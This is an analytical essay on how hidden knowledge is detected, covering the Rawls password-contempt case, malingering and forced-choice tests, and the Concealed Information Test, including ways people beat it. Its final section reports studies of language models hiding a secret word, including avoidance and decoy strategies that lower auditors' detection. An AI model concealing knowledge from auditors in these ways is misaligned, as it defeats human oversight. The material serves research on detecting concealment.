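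Unravelling also requires buyers to know that the seller has a certificate. In 1985 the economist Ronald Dye asked what happens if some people have no information and cannot prove that they have none. Suppose half the sellers never had their paintings valued. A seller with a poor valuation can then withhold it, and buyers cannot tell that seller from one who has no valuation.

Let t be the price that buyers pay a silent seller, in millions of pounds. A seller with a certificate shows it if his painting is worth more than t and keeps quiet otherwise. The silent sellers are then of two kinds. Sellers without certificates are half of all sellers, and their paintings are worth 1/2 on average. Sellers hiding certificates are t/2 of all sellers, and their paintings are worth t/2 on average. The price has to equal the average value of a silent seller's painting:

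t = (1/2 × 1/2 + t/2 × t/2) / (1/2 + t/2).

This simplifies to t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Sellers with paintings worth less than about £414,000 keep quiet, and the unravelling stops there. The probability that a silent seller is hiding a certificate is

(t/2) / (1/2 + t/2) ≈ 0.29.

This probability was 50% before the seller had a chance to speak. His silence makes it more likely that he has no certificate, because most sellers with certificates have shown them. It still lowers the painting's expected value from £500,000 to £414,000.

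Buyers can't tell sellers who have no certificate from sellers who are hiding one, so both groups receive the same price, £414,000. Sellers with no certificate have paintings worth £500,000 on average, so they lose £86,000 on average. Sellers hiding a certificate have paintings worth £207,000 on average, so they receive twice that value.

If a proportion u of sellers have no certificate, the probability that a silent seller is hiding one is 1 − √u, which falls as ignorance becomes more common.

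| Sellers with certificates | They keep quiet below | Probability that a silent seller is hiding a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | £414,000 | 29% |
| 90% | £240,000 | 68% |
| 99% | £91,000 | 90% |

As ignorance becomes rarer, the outcome moves back towards unravelling. The same "I don't know" is therefore more believable when many others in the speaker's position really do not know.

Dye's informed sellers reveal themselves because many of them have good news. If knowing the safe's code can only get a man into trouble, nobody who knows it will come forward, and silence leaves the investigator's estimate at 30%. The investigator can give some of them a reason to come forward by offering a reward. Suppose that 30 people in 100 know the code and half of these would sell it for £10,000. If a man stays silent after the offer, the probability that he knows the code falls from 30% to 18%. The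 offer doesn't harm people who don't know the code. Some of them might invent one to get the money, but the investigator can try it on the safe before paying.

### Francis Rawls and the forgotten passwords

Courts more often use threats. In 2015 a federal court in Pennsylvania jailed Francis Rawls, a former Philadelphia police sergeant, for not unlocking two hard drives. According to *United States v. Apple Macpro Computer* (2020), the Third Circuit appeals decision that later freed him, police were investigating whether he had accessed child pornography. They seized two iPhones and a computer with the two encrypted drives attached, and a judge ordered him to produce the devices in unencrypted form. Rawls went to a police station with his lawyer and opened one of the phones by entering three separate passwords. He said he could not remember the passwords to the drives, and entered several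 wrong ones.

The government had plenty of evidence that did not come from Rawls. Analysts found the password to his computer and, on it, records of thousands of downloads of known child pornography. The files themselves were on the encrypted drives. His sister told officers that he had shown her hundreds of such images from those drives. According to FindLaw, she also described him entering passwords from memory, and a detective said Rawls had originally withheld his password to keep the police out of his computer.

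The wrong passwords proved very little, because Rawls could have typed them whether he had forgotten the right ones or was pretending to have forgotten. The other evidence was stronger, but most of it showed only that he had once known the passwords, which nobody disputed. The court had to infer that he still knew them from how he had used the drives, his memory for other passwords and his obvious motive for hiding the contents. Forgetting was possible, but it would have happened just when it benefited him.

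### The legal test

Rawls argued that making him unlock the drives would violate the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, under which nobody can be forced to be a witness against himself in a criminal case. An act can count as testimony. In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), the Supreme Court reasoned that someone who hands over papers under an order implicitly admits that they exist, that he has them and that he believes they are the ones demanded. But the government may still compel the act if these facts are a "foregone conclusion", meaning that his admission would add little or nothing to what the government already knows.

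In *Compelled Decryption and the Privilege Against Self-Incrimination*, the legal scholar Orin Kerr argues that a person who enters a password asserts only that they know it. Kerr says, for example, that he knows the passcode to his sister's phone but has no idea what is on it. So on his view, the government may order someone to unlock a device if it can show independently that the person knows the password, even if it does not know what files it will find.

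This matches the cryptographers' distinction between a secret and the fact of knowing it. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2018) says that officers gave Rawls a private space to enter his passwords. If he had entered the right ones, the officers would have learned that he knew them, but not what they were.

Kerr accepts that the government cannot use an order just to find out who knows a password. Suppose police find an encrypted computer in a home with three residents and have no evidence about who uses it. If a court ordered all three to enter the password, the one who succeeded would reveal that they knew it, which the police did not already know. Each resident may therefore refuse.

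Courts have not settled how certain the government must be that a person knows the password. Of two federal trial courts that Kerr describes, one required "clear and convincing" evidence, and the other required only that it be more likely than not. Courts also disagree about what the government must know. In 2012 another federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, refused to enforce an order because the government had not shown that it knew what files, if any, were on the drives, or that the suspect could decrypt them. Kerr thinks that requiring knowledge of the files confuses unlocking a drive with searching it. According to a primer from NACDL, an association of American criminal defence lawyers, this disagreement has persisted.

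The Eleventh Circuit's case involved TrueCrypt, a program that can store files in a hidden volume the police can't detect. Kerr notes that an order to produce every file in decrypted form might force a suspect to reveal such a volume, so he suggests ordering people only to enter passwords at prompts they can see. This avoids another demand to prove a negative, since someone who has unlocked everything can't show that no hidden volume remains.

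Reason's *Border Agents Can Lie to Search Your Phone* (2026) describes the prosecution of Samuel Tunick, a US traveller who apparently gave border agents a "duress password" that erased his phone instead of unlocking it. Trying a code on a safe normally shows whether it is right, but here the check destroyed what the agents were looking for. The erasure was still evidence that the person who supplied the code knew something about the phone, because someone who knew nothing about it would be about as unlikely to guess its duress password as its real one.

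### Who has to prove what

According to the Department of Justice's brief, the government called four witnesses at Rawls's contempt hearing, while Rawls did not testify, call any witnesses or offer any documents. The trial court held that, "in the absence of any explanation" from him, the government's evidence was enough. An earlier judge had called his claimed memory loss a "deliberate ruse".

The Third Circuit upheld the contempt finding in *United States v. Apple Macpro Computer* (2017). A summary of the decision cites a Supreme Court case that puts the burden of showing that compliance is impossible on the person accused of contempt. For someone who has forgotten a password, this comes close to requiring a proof of ignorance. He can't prove his ignorance by anything he does at the keyboard, but he may have other evidence, such as medical records of a head injury, or emails from before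 the seizure in which he asks for help with a lost password. A secret-keeper is unlikely to have sent such emails before he had a reason to pretend. But many people who forget a password tell nobody.

The court ordered that Rawls stay in jail until he complied. In February 2020 the Third Circuit ruled two to one that a federal statute limited his confinement to 18 months because he counted as a witness under it. By then he had spent more than four years in custody without a criminal charge. The majority did not reconsider the finding that he remembered the passwords. The dissenting judge noted that Rawls had not challenged that finding in this appeal.

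### Why a longer sentence hurts people who do not know

Lawyers say that a person jailed for civil contempt carries "the keys of the prison in his own pocket", because he can leave as soon as he obeys. The dissenting judge applied the phrase to Rawls, but it is true only of someone who can obey. A man who really has forgotten his password cannot free himself this way, and keeping him in jail longer punishes him more without making him any more able to comply.

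Suppose that courts have jailed 100 people for failing to unlock their devices. Ninety remember their passwords and ten have forgotten them. Each year, half of those who remember and are still in jail give in. After 18 months, about 32 of those who remember are still in jail, so the ten who have forgotten make up 24% of the prisoners. After four years, only about six who remember are left, and the ten make up 64%. The longer a prisoner has been in jail, the more likely it is that they are telling the truth about having forgotten.

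A court should not believe everyone who stays in jail long enough, because some secret-keepers have very good reasons not to give in. The judge who wrote separately in support of Rawls's release pointed out that the suspected offences could carry a minimum of 15 years in prison and a maximum of 30, even for a first offender. If unlocking a drive would add 15 years to a man's sentence, he may prefer four years in jail, or ten. If none of the 90 gives in, the proportion who have forgotten stays at 10% however long the court waits. The court cannot tell from a man's refusal alone whether secret-keepers in his position would eventually give in.

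Such a man would talk only if the penalty for silence exceeded what he expects to suffer by talking, which in this example is 15 years. Everyone a court wrongly disbelieved would face the same penalty. Each year added to the penalty would do those people more harm, but it would help only if it persuaded more secret-keepers to talk. A smaller penalty would do less harm but might persuade nobody. In Rawls's case, unlocking the drives might have added less than 15 years to his sentence, because the same judge thought that the government already had enough evidence to convict him.

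An authority can instead promise not to use a device's contents against the person who unlocks it. Someone hiding the password then has less to lose by revealing it, and someone who has forgotten it is no worse off. This is useful if the authority wants to find a missing child or identify other offenders, but much less useful if its main purpose is to convict the person who holds the password.

### Whether to draw an inference from silence

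The case for drawing an inference is that an innocent person usually gains by explaining himself. If Rawls had forgotten his passwords, he could have testified about when he last used them and how he had chosen them, and the government could have checked some of what he said. Refusing to draw any inference would also let the person with the best information withhold it without consequence. When other evidence shows that someone regularly used a device, it seems reasonable to expect him to say something about what has changed.

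The case against treating silence as evidence of concealment is that people also stay silent for reasons unrelated to the secret. They may be following a lawyer's advice, frightened, afraid of revealing something else, or unable to add anything to "I forgot". Suppose an investigator starts with a 30% probability that someone is hiding a secret, and 90% of secret-keepers offer no explanation. If 20% of people who have really forgotten also offer none, silence raises the probability to 66%. If 60% of them offer none, it rises only to 39%. A court rarely knows which figure is closer to the truth, because it cannot identify the people who have really forgotten and so cannot measure how often they stay silent.

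Punishing silence also changes what secret-keepers do. If 70 of 100 suspects don't know the secret and give honest accounts, while the 30 who know it keep quiet, then giving an account clears a suspect. But if courts start to treat silence as a sign of guilt, 20 of the 30 might make up accounts instead. If the investigator can't tell the false accounts from the true ones, anyone who gives an account now has a 22% chance (20 of 90) of being a secret-keeper, and the 70 innocent people are worse off than before.

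American juries may not treat a criminal defendant's refusal to testify as evidence of guilt, whereas English law has allowed some inferences from silence since 1994. The argument for caution is strongest when there is little evidence besides silence, as there would be for each of Kerr's three residents. Rawls's silence was only a small part of the case against him, since the download records and his sister's statement would have made his claim hard to believe even if he had testified.

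## How tests detect people who pretend not to know

American judges tell jurors to consider a witness's manner when deciding whether to believe him. A juror might have to judge this way whether a man who says he forgot a password is lying. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged strangers' statements without training or equipment. On average, these people were right 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

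Such impressions give an investigator very little evidence. Suppose he thinks there is a 30% chance that a suspect is hiding the code to a safe, then feels that the suspect is lying. By Bond and DePaulo's figures, liars give that impression 47% of the time and honest people 39% of the time, so his estimate should rise only to 34%. If the suspect seems honest, it should fall to 27%.

Police officers, judges, psychiatrists and other professionals did no better than ordinary people at judging the same statements, so experience does not seem to help. People who watched a silent video were right 50.5% of the time, compared with 53% for people who only heard the speaker. Those who had seen or heard the speaker before did a little better than those who had not (56% against 52%), perhaps because they knew something about how the speaker normally behaves.

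Bond and DePaulo also found that speakers with a motive to be believed looked less honest than speakers without one. They suspect the cause is fear of being disbelieved, which an honest suspect may feel as strongly as a liar.

One reason for these poor results is that liars and truth-tellers behave much alike. *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection* (Verschuere, Lin and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of 88 kinds of behaviour in which the typical difference between the two groups was a tenth of a standard deviation, so they overlapped by 96%. People also look for the wrong things. *Unraveling the Misconception About Deception and Nervous Behavior* (2020) describes an experiment in which observers watched for nervousness, but the smugglers seemed less nervous than the non-smugglers. The observers were right only 39% of the time.

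Verschuere and colleagues found that people judged statements more accurately when told to consider only how detailed they were. In one of the nine studies, interviewers spoke to 44 people, rated the detail in each account from 0 to 10, and believed anyone who scored 6 or more. They were right 79% of the time. In two other studies, people who judged only detail were right 59% and 66% of the time, compared with 54% and 59% for people who had to weigh several signs.

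This method fails against someone who says "I don't know", because an honest "I don't know" contains no detail either. It may sometimes fail on fuller accounts too. In *Arabic within culture forensic interviews* (2024), observers told to look for detail recognised a lying interviewee 23% of the time, compared with 43% for observers without that instruction. The study had only one lying interviewee, who may have been good at inventing details. In *I Told You So!* (2026), people who knew which features of speech are informative were somewhat better at recognising truths, but no better at recognising lies.

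### Scoring below chance

An investigator can give a person a forced-choice test instead of judging how they talk. The person must pick one of two listed answers to each question, even if they say they have no idea. Someone who doesn't know the answers should get about half right. If they know the answers and avoid them, they will get fewer right. Getting every question wrong takes as much knowledge as getting every question right.

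On a test of 25 two-choice questions, there are 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million, equally likely ways to guess, and 726,206 of them contain seven or fewer right answers. A guesser will therefore score seven or less about 2% of the time. The table compares a guesser with a pretender who lets himself give the right answer to 30% of the questions.

| Suspect anyone who scores at most | Guessers wrongly suspected | Pretenders caught |
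|---|---|---|
| 9 | 11.5% | 81% |
| 8 | 5.4% | 68% |
| 7 | 2.2% | 51% |
| 6 | 0.7% | 34% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 19% |

More questions would make the choice of cut-off much easier. With 100 questions and a cut-off of 40, the test would catch about 99% of these pretenders and wrongly suspect 3% of guessers. But few crimes have 100 details that the culprit must have noticed and nobody else could know.

In *Successful use of the forced choice test for detecting concealment of semantic memory*, Ashkenazi, Goldzweig and colleagues (2024) reviewed seven studies in which untrained people committed a pretend crime and then denied knowing about it. With the cut-off set so that 5% of people who were only guessing would fail, the tests caught between 27% and 59% of the liars, and 46% on average. At that average rate, a failed test would raise the investigator's estimate that a suspect is hiding knowledge from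 30% to 80%, and a passed test would lower it only to 20%.

The calculated 5% holds only if an ignorant person finds both answers equally plausible. If the wrong answers are slightly more plausible, so that ignorant people choose the right one 40% of the time, 15% of them will score seven or less out of 25. Testers therefore try out the questions on people who cannot know the answers. Ashkenazi and colleagues wrote 115 questions about their own college, gave them to 20 outsiders, and kept only those that 30% to 70% of the outsiders got right.

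The researchers then asked 277 students to pretend that they did not study at their college, as members of a criminal organisation might deny belonging to it. The students had to hide general facts, such as the name of the college president, rather than memories of something they had done.

This difference matters for explaining why liars score so low. One theory is that they avoid the right answers because those answers remind them of the crime. Another is that they try to look as if they are guessing but misjudge how often a guesser is right. General facts about a college carry little emotion, so the first theory predicts that the test will work less well with such facts. It worked about as well as in the earlier studies of pretend crimes, which supports the second theory. The comparison is indirect, though, because no group in this experiment hid a crime.

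### Claims of amnesia for a crime

*Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* (Jelicic, 2018) reports that about 20% to 30% of people who have committed violent crimes say they cannot remember them. Some are telling the truth, since heavy drinking, certain drugs and head injuries can stop the brain from storing memories, but others are lying. At the start of the Nuremberg trials, the Nazi politician Rudolf Hess said he could not remember what he had done in the preceding years, and the psychiatrists who examined him all agreed that his amnesia was genuine. Some weeks later, when he realised that claiming amnesia stopped him from answering the charges, Hess announced that he had been pretending.

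Jelicic describes a 29-year-old man, "Randy", who had stabbed his girlfriend to death and said he remembered nothing about it. Forensic scientists had reconstructed the stabbing from blood spatter, wounds and other evidence, and nobody had told Randy or his lawyer what they found. The testers used these findings to write 25 two-option questions, such as whether he had stabbed her once in the chest and twice in the neck or the other way round. Ten forensic psychologists who did not know the answers picked the more plausible option for each question. Their choices showed that five questions were unbalanced, so the testers removed those and kept 20.

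Randy got 14 of the 20 wrong. Someone who was guessing would do at least that badly just under 6% of the time. Jelicic concludes that there was a less than 6% chance that Randy's amnesia was genuine, but that figure is the chance of such a low score if he was guessing. The chance that he was guessing, given his score, also depends on how likely genuine amnesia seemed beforehand and how often pretenders score that low. If pretenders answer 30% of questions correctly, 61% of them would score six or fewer out of 20. An investigator who had thought genuine amnesia and pretence equally likely should then put the chance of genuine amnesia at 9%. One who had thought 30% of such men were pretending should put it at 18%.

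Other evidence also counted against Randy. He had taken no alcohol or drugs and had no illness that would explain the amnesia. He said he remembered nothing, whereas people with real amnesia usually remember some fragments. He also scored 32 on a questionnaire about improbable symptoms, where a score of 17 is already suspicious. The court did not believe him and sentenced him to 12 years in prison.

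The further a score falls below chance, the less supporting evidence it needs. *The Detection of Malingered Amnesia* (Zago, Piacquadio and colleagues, 2019) describes a 64-year-old man, charged with murdering his wife, whom psychologists tested with a list of 20 words. He recalled four of them unaided. When he had to pick each word from a pair, he chose only three correctly. Someone guessing would score that low about once in 780 attempts.

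Zago and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which 40 volunteers stabbed a realistic mannequin with a fake knife. Half then pretended to have amnesia and half answered honestly. On 25 two-option questions about the scene, the pretenders as a group scored well below chance. The researchers also recorded how the volunteers moved a computer mouse while answering other questions, and four classifiers told pretenders from honest volunteers with 85% to 92% accuracy. A heat-sensing camera did worse. The pretenders were slightly cooler than the honest group, although earlier studies had found that liars' faces grow warmer around the eyes.

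The mouse result is less useful than it sounds because all 40 volunteers had committed the stabbing. When asked whether they remembered the mannequin's face, honest volunteers answered "yes" and pretenders answered "no". The classifiers therefore learned to separate people who admit what they know from people who deny it. An investigator needs to separate pretenders from people who truthfully say they do not know, but the study included no such people.

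Pretending to forget can also weaken the memory itself. Mangiulli, van Oorsouw and colleagues (2018), in *Feigning Amnesia Moderately Impairs Memory for a Mock Crime Video*, showed 111 people a film of a violent attack and told them to imagine that they were the attacker. One group then pretended to have forgotten it, another confessed everything, and a third answered no questions. A week later, all three groups tried to recall as much as they could. The confessors recalled 17% of the details and the pretenders recalled 13%. But those who had answered no questions recalled only 7%, far less than the pretenders.

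### The Test of Memory Malingering

Some people claim that their memory is bad in general, often to get compensation, so the tester has no secret facts to ask about. The Test of Memory Malingering instead uses new material, 50 line drawings of common objects. The tester shows the person the drawings, then presents pairs of drawings and asks which one in each pair the person has just seen. The tester then repeats the procedure, and may test recognition again 15 minutes later. Fewer than 45 correct answers in the second round or the final test suggests pretence.

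A person who scores 40 out of 50 on this test fails, even though guessing would give only about 25 right answers. The cut-off is set well above chance because the test is much easier than it looks, and most people with real memory disorders do well on it. A pretender who does not know this gives more wrong answers than a real patient would.

In *Using the yes/no recognition response pattern to detect memory malingering* (2013), Schindler, Kissler and colleagues gave the test to 20 people they had told to fake memory problems caused by depression, and to 20 who did their best. Sixteen of the pretenders scored below 45, and none of the others did. The pretenders' average score in the second round was 33, so most of them would have passed if only scores below chance had counted as faking.

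The absence of false alarms is weak evidence about patients, because the 20 people who did their best were healthy. Schindler and colleagues cite studies in which 45% to 76% of patients with moderate to severe dementia failed the test, so a tester who applied the usual cut-off to such patients would wrongly accuse many of them of faking. The test caught 16 of the 20 pretenders, but it may catch a smaller share of real claimants who fake, since people tend to exaggerate when an experimenter tells them to pretend. An earlier analysis found that the five most studied tests of this kind caught 69% of pretenders on average.

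The type of mistake can help separate pretenders from patients. Schindler and colleagues showed people 20 faces, then showed them the same faces along with 20 new ones and asked whether they had seen each one before. Pretenders failed to recognise about 10 of the 20 faces they had seen. Patients with dementia missed about 5, but they also claimed to have seen 7 of the new faces. Pretenders seem to imagine that everything looks new to a person without a memory, but many real patients find a lot of things vaguely familiar.

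Schindler and colleagues suspected anyone who called more than nine of the old faces new of pretending. This rule caught 14 of the 20 pretenders and wrongly flagged none of the 13 patients with dementia or the 51 with depression and similar disorders. Combined with the drawings, it caught 18 pretenders. Its purpose is also harder to guess. Eight of the pretenders guessed that the drawings were a test for faking, but none singled out the faces.

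Neither test is much use in a case like Randy's. A man who says he drank too much on the night of a crime does not claim to have a bad memory today. He can do his best on both tests and pass them, whether or not he remembers the crime.

### Pretenders who answer at random

A pretender who understands a forced-choice test will give right and wrong answers in roughly equal numbers, so that his score looks like an ignorant person's. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, report that 45% to 50% of pretenders in earlier experiments used this strategy, while about 40% chose wrong answers on purpose and fewer than 5% simply answered correctly. The share of pretenders the tests caught is close to the share who chose wrong answers on purpose.

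Warning people that they will be tested makes the problem worse. Orthey and colleagues asked people to fake red-green colour blindness and told them that tests would check whether it was genuine. Of the 79 who followed the instructions, 73 said afterwards that they had mixed right and wrong answers. A competent lawyer is likely to give a suspect a similar warning.

The tester can still check the order of the answers. People who try to produce a random sequence switch too often, because a run of four or five identical results does not look random to them. They change from right to wrong, or back, after about 60% of answers, compared with 50% for a guesser. This difference is too small to detect in a short test. With 20 questions, a tester who suspects anyone with at least 14 changes will wrongly suspect 3% of guessers and catch only 16% of people who switch 60% of the time. With 100 questions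 and a threshold of 59 changes, the tester will wrongly suspect about 4% and catch 57%. This may explain why checking the order added nothing in two of the pretend-crime studies that Ashkenazi and colleagues reviewed.

Orthey and colleagues used 100 questions, each showing a red square and a green square, and participants had to click the green one. The researchers compared the results with 5,000 computer-generated sets of random answers. A randomly chosen pretender would have a more suspicious number of switches than a randomly chosen computer-generated set 69% of the time. If every pretender had switched at a rate of exactly 60%, the figure would have been about 92%, so real pretenders must have varied a lot or switched less often.

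For about half of the participants, the researchers also made the squares fainter on some questions than on others. This should not affect someone who cannot tell the two colours apart, but a pretender may wonder whether even a colour-blind person could see the strongest colours. Some pretenders gave more right answers when the colours were strong, and others gave more wrong ones. A check for either pattern caught 28% of the pretenders and wrongly flagged 5% of the random sets. These figures assume that colour-blind people answer at random, because the researchers did not test any.

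Both checks depend on the pretender choosing his answers in his head. If he instead bases them on something unrelated to the question, such as whether the second hand of a clock is on the left or the right, his answers will have the same probabilities as a guesser's, and the tester will have to record something other than the answers to tell the two apart.

### The Concealed Information Test

The Concealed Information Test, formerly called the Guilty Knowledge Test, records the body's reactions. Suppose the investigator, who has learned the code from the owner, tapes sensors to the man's fingers and reads out five codes, including the real one, 7294. The man denies recognising any of them. If he never learned the code, 7294 will mean no more to him than the other four. If he did, he will recognise it and probably sweat slightly more, which makes his skin conduct electricity better for a few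 seconds. Recognition also tends to make people breathe less deeply and to slow their heart.

Unlike the ordinary lie detector, which looks for signs of lying, this test checks whether the true detail stands out from the others. It can do so whether the man tells the truth about four codes and lies about one, or says nothing at all.

An ignorant person will react most strongly to the true detail one time in five by chance, so the investigator asks about several details, such as where the safe was, what hid it and what it contained. With six independent questions, the probability that an ignorant person will react most strongly to the true detail every time is (1/5)⁶, or 1 in 15,625.

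Demanding all six would be a mistake, however. Suppose someone who knows the details has a 70% chance of reacting most strongly to the true one on each question. He will do so on all six questions in only 12% of tests. If the investigator requires only four or more out of six, the test will catch 74% of such people, and someone who does not know the details will fail 1.7% of the time.

Other versions measure reaction times or brain activity. In a typical reaction-time test, the person presses a "no" button for every item he claims not to recognise, and takes slightly longer over the one he is hiding. Researchers who measure brain activity look for the P300, a change in voltage on the scalp about a third of a second after someone sees something rare and meaningful. According to *Financial Incentive Does Not Affect P300 in the Complex Trial Protocol (CTP)* (2019), the true detail might make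 up 15% of the items and irrelevant details 70%. The other 15% are targets that require a different response, mainly to make sure the person is paying attention.

The investigator might not need to know the secret. In *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus*, Wolsink, Meijer and colleagues (2024) told some of their 81 participants where an imaginary terrorist attack would take place. All of them then watched a dot move across a map. When it passed the attack location, the informed participants breathed less deeply and their skin conductance rose, while the others showed neither reaction. However, the researchers already knew the location and the result is for groups, so it does not show that they could have found the location from one person's reactions.

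### How accurate the test is

*Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* (2012) describes an analysis of 80 laboratory studies with 5,198 participants. People who knew the details and people who did not differed in skin conductance by 1.55 standard deviations on average. If reactions follow a bell curve in both groups, and one person is picked at random from each, the person who knows the details will react more strongly 86% of the time. In studies of pretend crimes the difference was 2.1 standard deviations, which raises this to 93%. *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test* (2019) reports smaller average differences for breathing (1.11 standard deviations) and heart rate (0.89).

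*Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test* (2013) reports that tests of this type detected 83% of people who were hiding knowledge and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. At these rates, a failed test would raise the investigator's estimate that someone is hiding knowledge from 30% to 90%, and a passed test would lower it to 7%. These tests are far more accurate than human judgement, and passing one is more informative than passing a test in the forced-choice experiments.

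Laboratory studies probably overstate the test's accuracy. A volunteer who has just stolen something from an office on an experimenter's instructions remembers it vividly, but a real burglar may never have noticed the colour of the curtains. If so, he is guilty but does not know the answer to a question about them. Gamer and Berti (2012), in *P300 amplitudes in the concealed information test*, tested 20 people a week after a pretend crime. Their skin reacted more strongly to central details than to minor ones, while the P300 depended less on how deeply they had processed a detail.

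Some people also hardly react to anything. *The effect of age-related decline in physiological activity on the concealed information test* (2026) excluded nine of its 28 participants from the skin-response comparison because they showed no skin response at all in at least one part of the experiment. Among the other 19, the difference in skin response between hiding an answer and not knowing it was 0.63 standard deviations, well below the usual figure. Breathing showed no significant difference.

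### Countermeasures and informed innocents

It is hard to stop sweating on purpose, but a secret-keeper can instead make himself react to the wrong details, for example by curling his toes or doing a difficult sum in his head when he hears them. If each of the five details becomes equally likely to produce his strongest reaction, he will fail the test exactly as often as someone who doesn't know the secret.

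In 2004 the psychologist J. Peter Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that people can learn to beat a P300 test. The test caught 82% of people who only hid what they knew, but 18% of those who had also learned to make small secret responses to irrelevant items. The extra mental work slowed the second group down, so a tester who also timed their button presses had some chance of noticing. Testers can keep adding measurements like this, and someone hiding a secret would then have to imitate an ignorant person on each one.

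*Deception research today* (2014) points out that the test separates culprits from innocent people only if the innocent people lack the culprit's knowledge. An innocent person may have read about the crime in a newspaper, found the body, or heard the details from a police officer in an earlier interview. If a fifth of innocent suspects have learned the details and react to them as culprits do, the share of innocent people who fail rises from 4% to about 20%. A failed test then raises the investigator's estimate of the probability of guilt from 30% to 64%, instead of to 90%.

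The test is still correct in these cases, because the people who failed it do know the details. An innocent man who read them in the newspaper can say so before the test, and the investigator can drop those questions. If he denies knowing them because he is afraid of looking guilty, he is hiding what he knows, which is what the test is meant to detect. A forced-choice test can't establish guilt either, since an innocent man may avoid right answers that he learned by accident.

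The best protection is to keep some details secret from the start, as the Dutch investigators did with Randy. The police must then choose which facts to withhold from reporters, lawyers and most of their own officers, often before they have a suspect.

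## What language models give away while hiding something

A person who says only "I don't know" tells an investigator very little. A language model can rarely give only that answer, because people ask it for stories, essays and jokes, which require it to choose a subject, a setting and a tone. If a secret influences any of those choices, the text leaks information about the secret.

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, looked for such leaks in seven models. They gave each model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. They used 15 words, including "violin", "patience" and "invoice". A reader, normally another copy of the same model, then saw two stories that hid different words and had to say which one went with a given word, so guessing would be right half the time.

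No story contained its secret word, but when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was hiding "violin", it described a slender stringed instrument and a bow. Claude Opus 4.6, hiding "lighthouse", wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening to polish a large lens. The table shows how often the reader chose the right story, first when the model was told not to reveal the word, then when it was given a stricter instruction.

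| Model | "Do not reveal the word" | "Avoid everything associated with it" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% |

Most of the models hid the word better when told to keep it secret. Without that instruction, the reader was right 97% to 100% of the time for Llama, DeepSeek, Sonnet and GPT-5.4. For Opus, the reader was right 78% of the time with or without the instruction.

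Holtzman and West also treat the scores of GPT-5.4 and Gemini in the first column as leaks because they are below 50%, but this is doubtful. Each model's score comes from about 420 judgements of only 15 stories, which the reader saw repeatedly in different pairs. GPT-5.4 always picked the right story for "entropy" and never for "bracket". If scores for single words have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, an average over 15 words has a standard error of about 9 points, so 42% could easily be chance. The high scores are more reliable, because when Holtzman and West repeated the test with 15 randomly chosen nouns, readers were right 60% to 70% of the time with Llama, DeepSeek and the two Claude models.

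### Avoiding the subject

Under the stricter instruction, the models had to avoid any theme, image or wording that someone could associate with the secret. Opus, hiding "patience", wrote about a man who throws a plate at the wall, drives at over ninety and smashes up a desk. A reader who has to match "patience" to one of two stories will naturally pick the other story, which is why most of the scores in the second column are so far below 50%. But the story still depends on the secret, so a reader who always chose the story that seemed to fit worse would be right 75% of the time with Opus and 91% with GPT-5.4.

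To use this trick, the reader has to know which instruction the model received. If Opus is equally likely to have received either, a reader who always picks the better fit will be right 78% of the time in one case and 25% in the other, or 52% on average. When Holtzman and West told the reader to look for conspicuous absences, it was right 60% of the time with Opus and 70% with Grok, but still less than half the time with the other four models.

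Avoidance also worked quite well against a reader that was not given any candidate words. In a separate test, the reader saw one story and had up to 20 guesses at the secret word. It guessed the word in 45 of 210 trials under the first instruction and in 2 of 210 under the stricter one.

Sonnet's attempts at avoidance gave away information about the secret. It set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, including those that hid "violin" and "copper", but set the story that hid "lighthouse" in a hospital waiting room. A reader who saw only that story could learn nothing from its setting, but one who had also seen the others could narrow the secret down from 15 words to the four or five whose stories had no lighthouse.

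Holtzman and West had more success with a decoy. They told the model to avoid thinking about the secret by concentrating on a second word. With Llama, the reader's score for the real secret fell to 51%, while the score for the decoy was 71%. The decoy only partly protected Opus and DeepSeek, lowering the reader's scores by 16 to 19 points, and it hardly helped Sonnet. A decoy hides the secret only if the choice of decoy doesn't depend on the secret. Holtzman and West took each decoy from a fixed number of places further down their word list, so a reader with the list could have used the decoy to work out the secret.

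### A joke that fits every secret

When Holtzman and West asked for a short joke instead of a story, the leak disappeared, and readers were right between 46% and 55% of the time. For 11 of the 15 secrets, including "violin", "justice" and "freedom", Opus told the same joke, that scientists don't trust atoms because they make up everything. No reader could have used that joke to tell those secrets apart.

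The outputs in this case really were indistinguishable, because Opus tended to tell the same joke. This took no skill at imitation, just as a man who answers every question with "I don't know" needs no such skill to hide what he knows.

But Opus told the atoms joke only when it had a secret. For the other four secrets, and in all 15 runs without a secret, it told a joke about a man asking a librarian for books on paranoia. A tester who had seen all 30 jokes could therefore take the atoms joke as a sign that Opus was hiding some word, though not which. The cause may have been the wording of the prompts rather than secrecy, because only the prompt without a secret told the model that it was a creative writer. Also, one joke per secret cannot show that the probabilities are the same, which indistinguishability requires.

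Short texts have less room for leaks, but length only partly explains the differences. Jokes of about 450 words leaked roughly as much as stories did for Sonnet (72%) and DeepSeek (70%), yet among five-paragraph essays of about 380 words, only Llama's leaked clearly (71%). Holtzman and West suggest that the essay's rigid form leaves fewer choices for the secret to influence. A developer could protect a secret by restricting what the model writes, but people usually want variety in its writing.

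### Looking for concealment in unrelated stories

In Holtzman and West's main test, the reader knew which word to look for. An auditor who suspects a model is hiding knowledge may not know what it is about. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) tested whether such an auditor could still detect the concealment.

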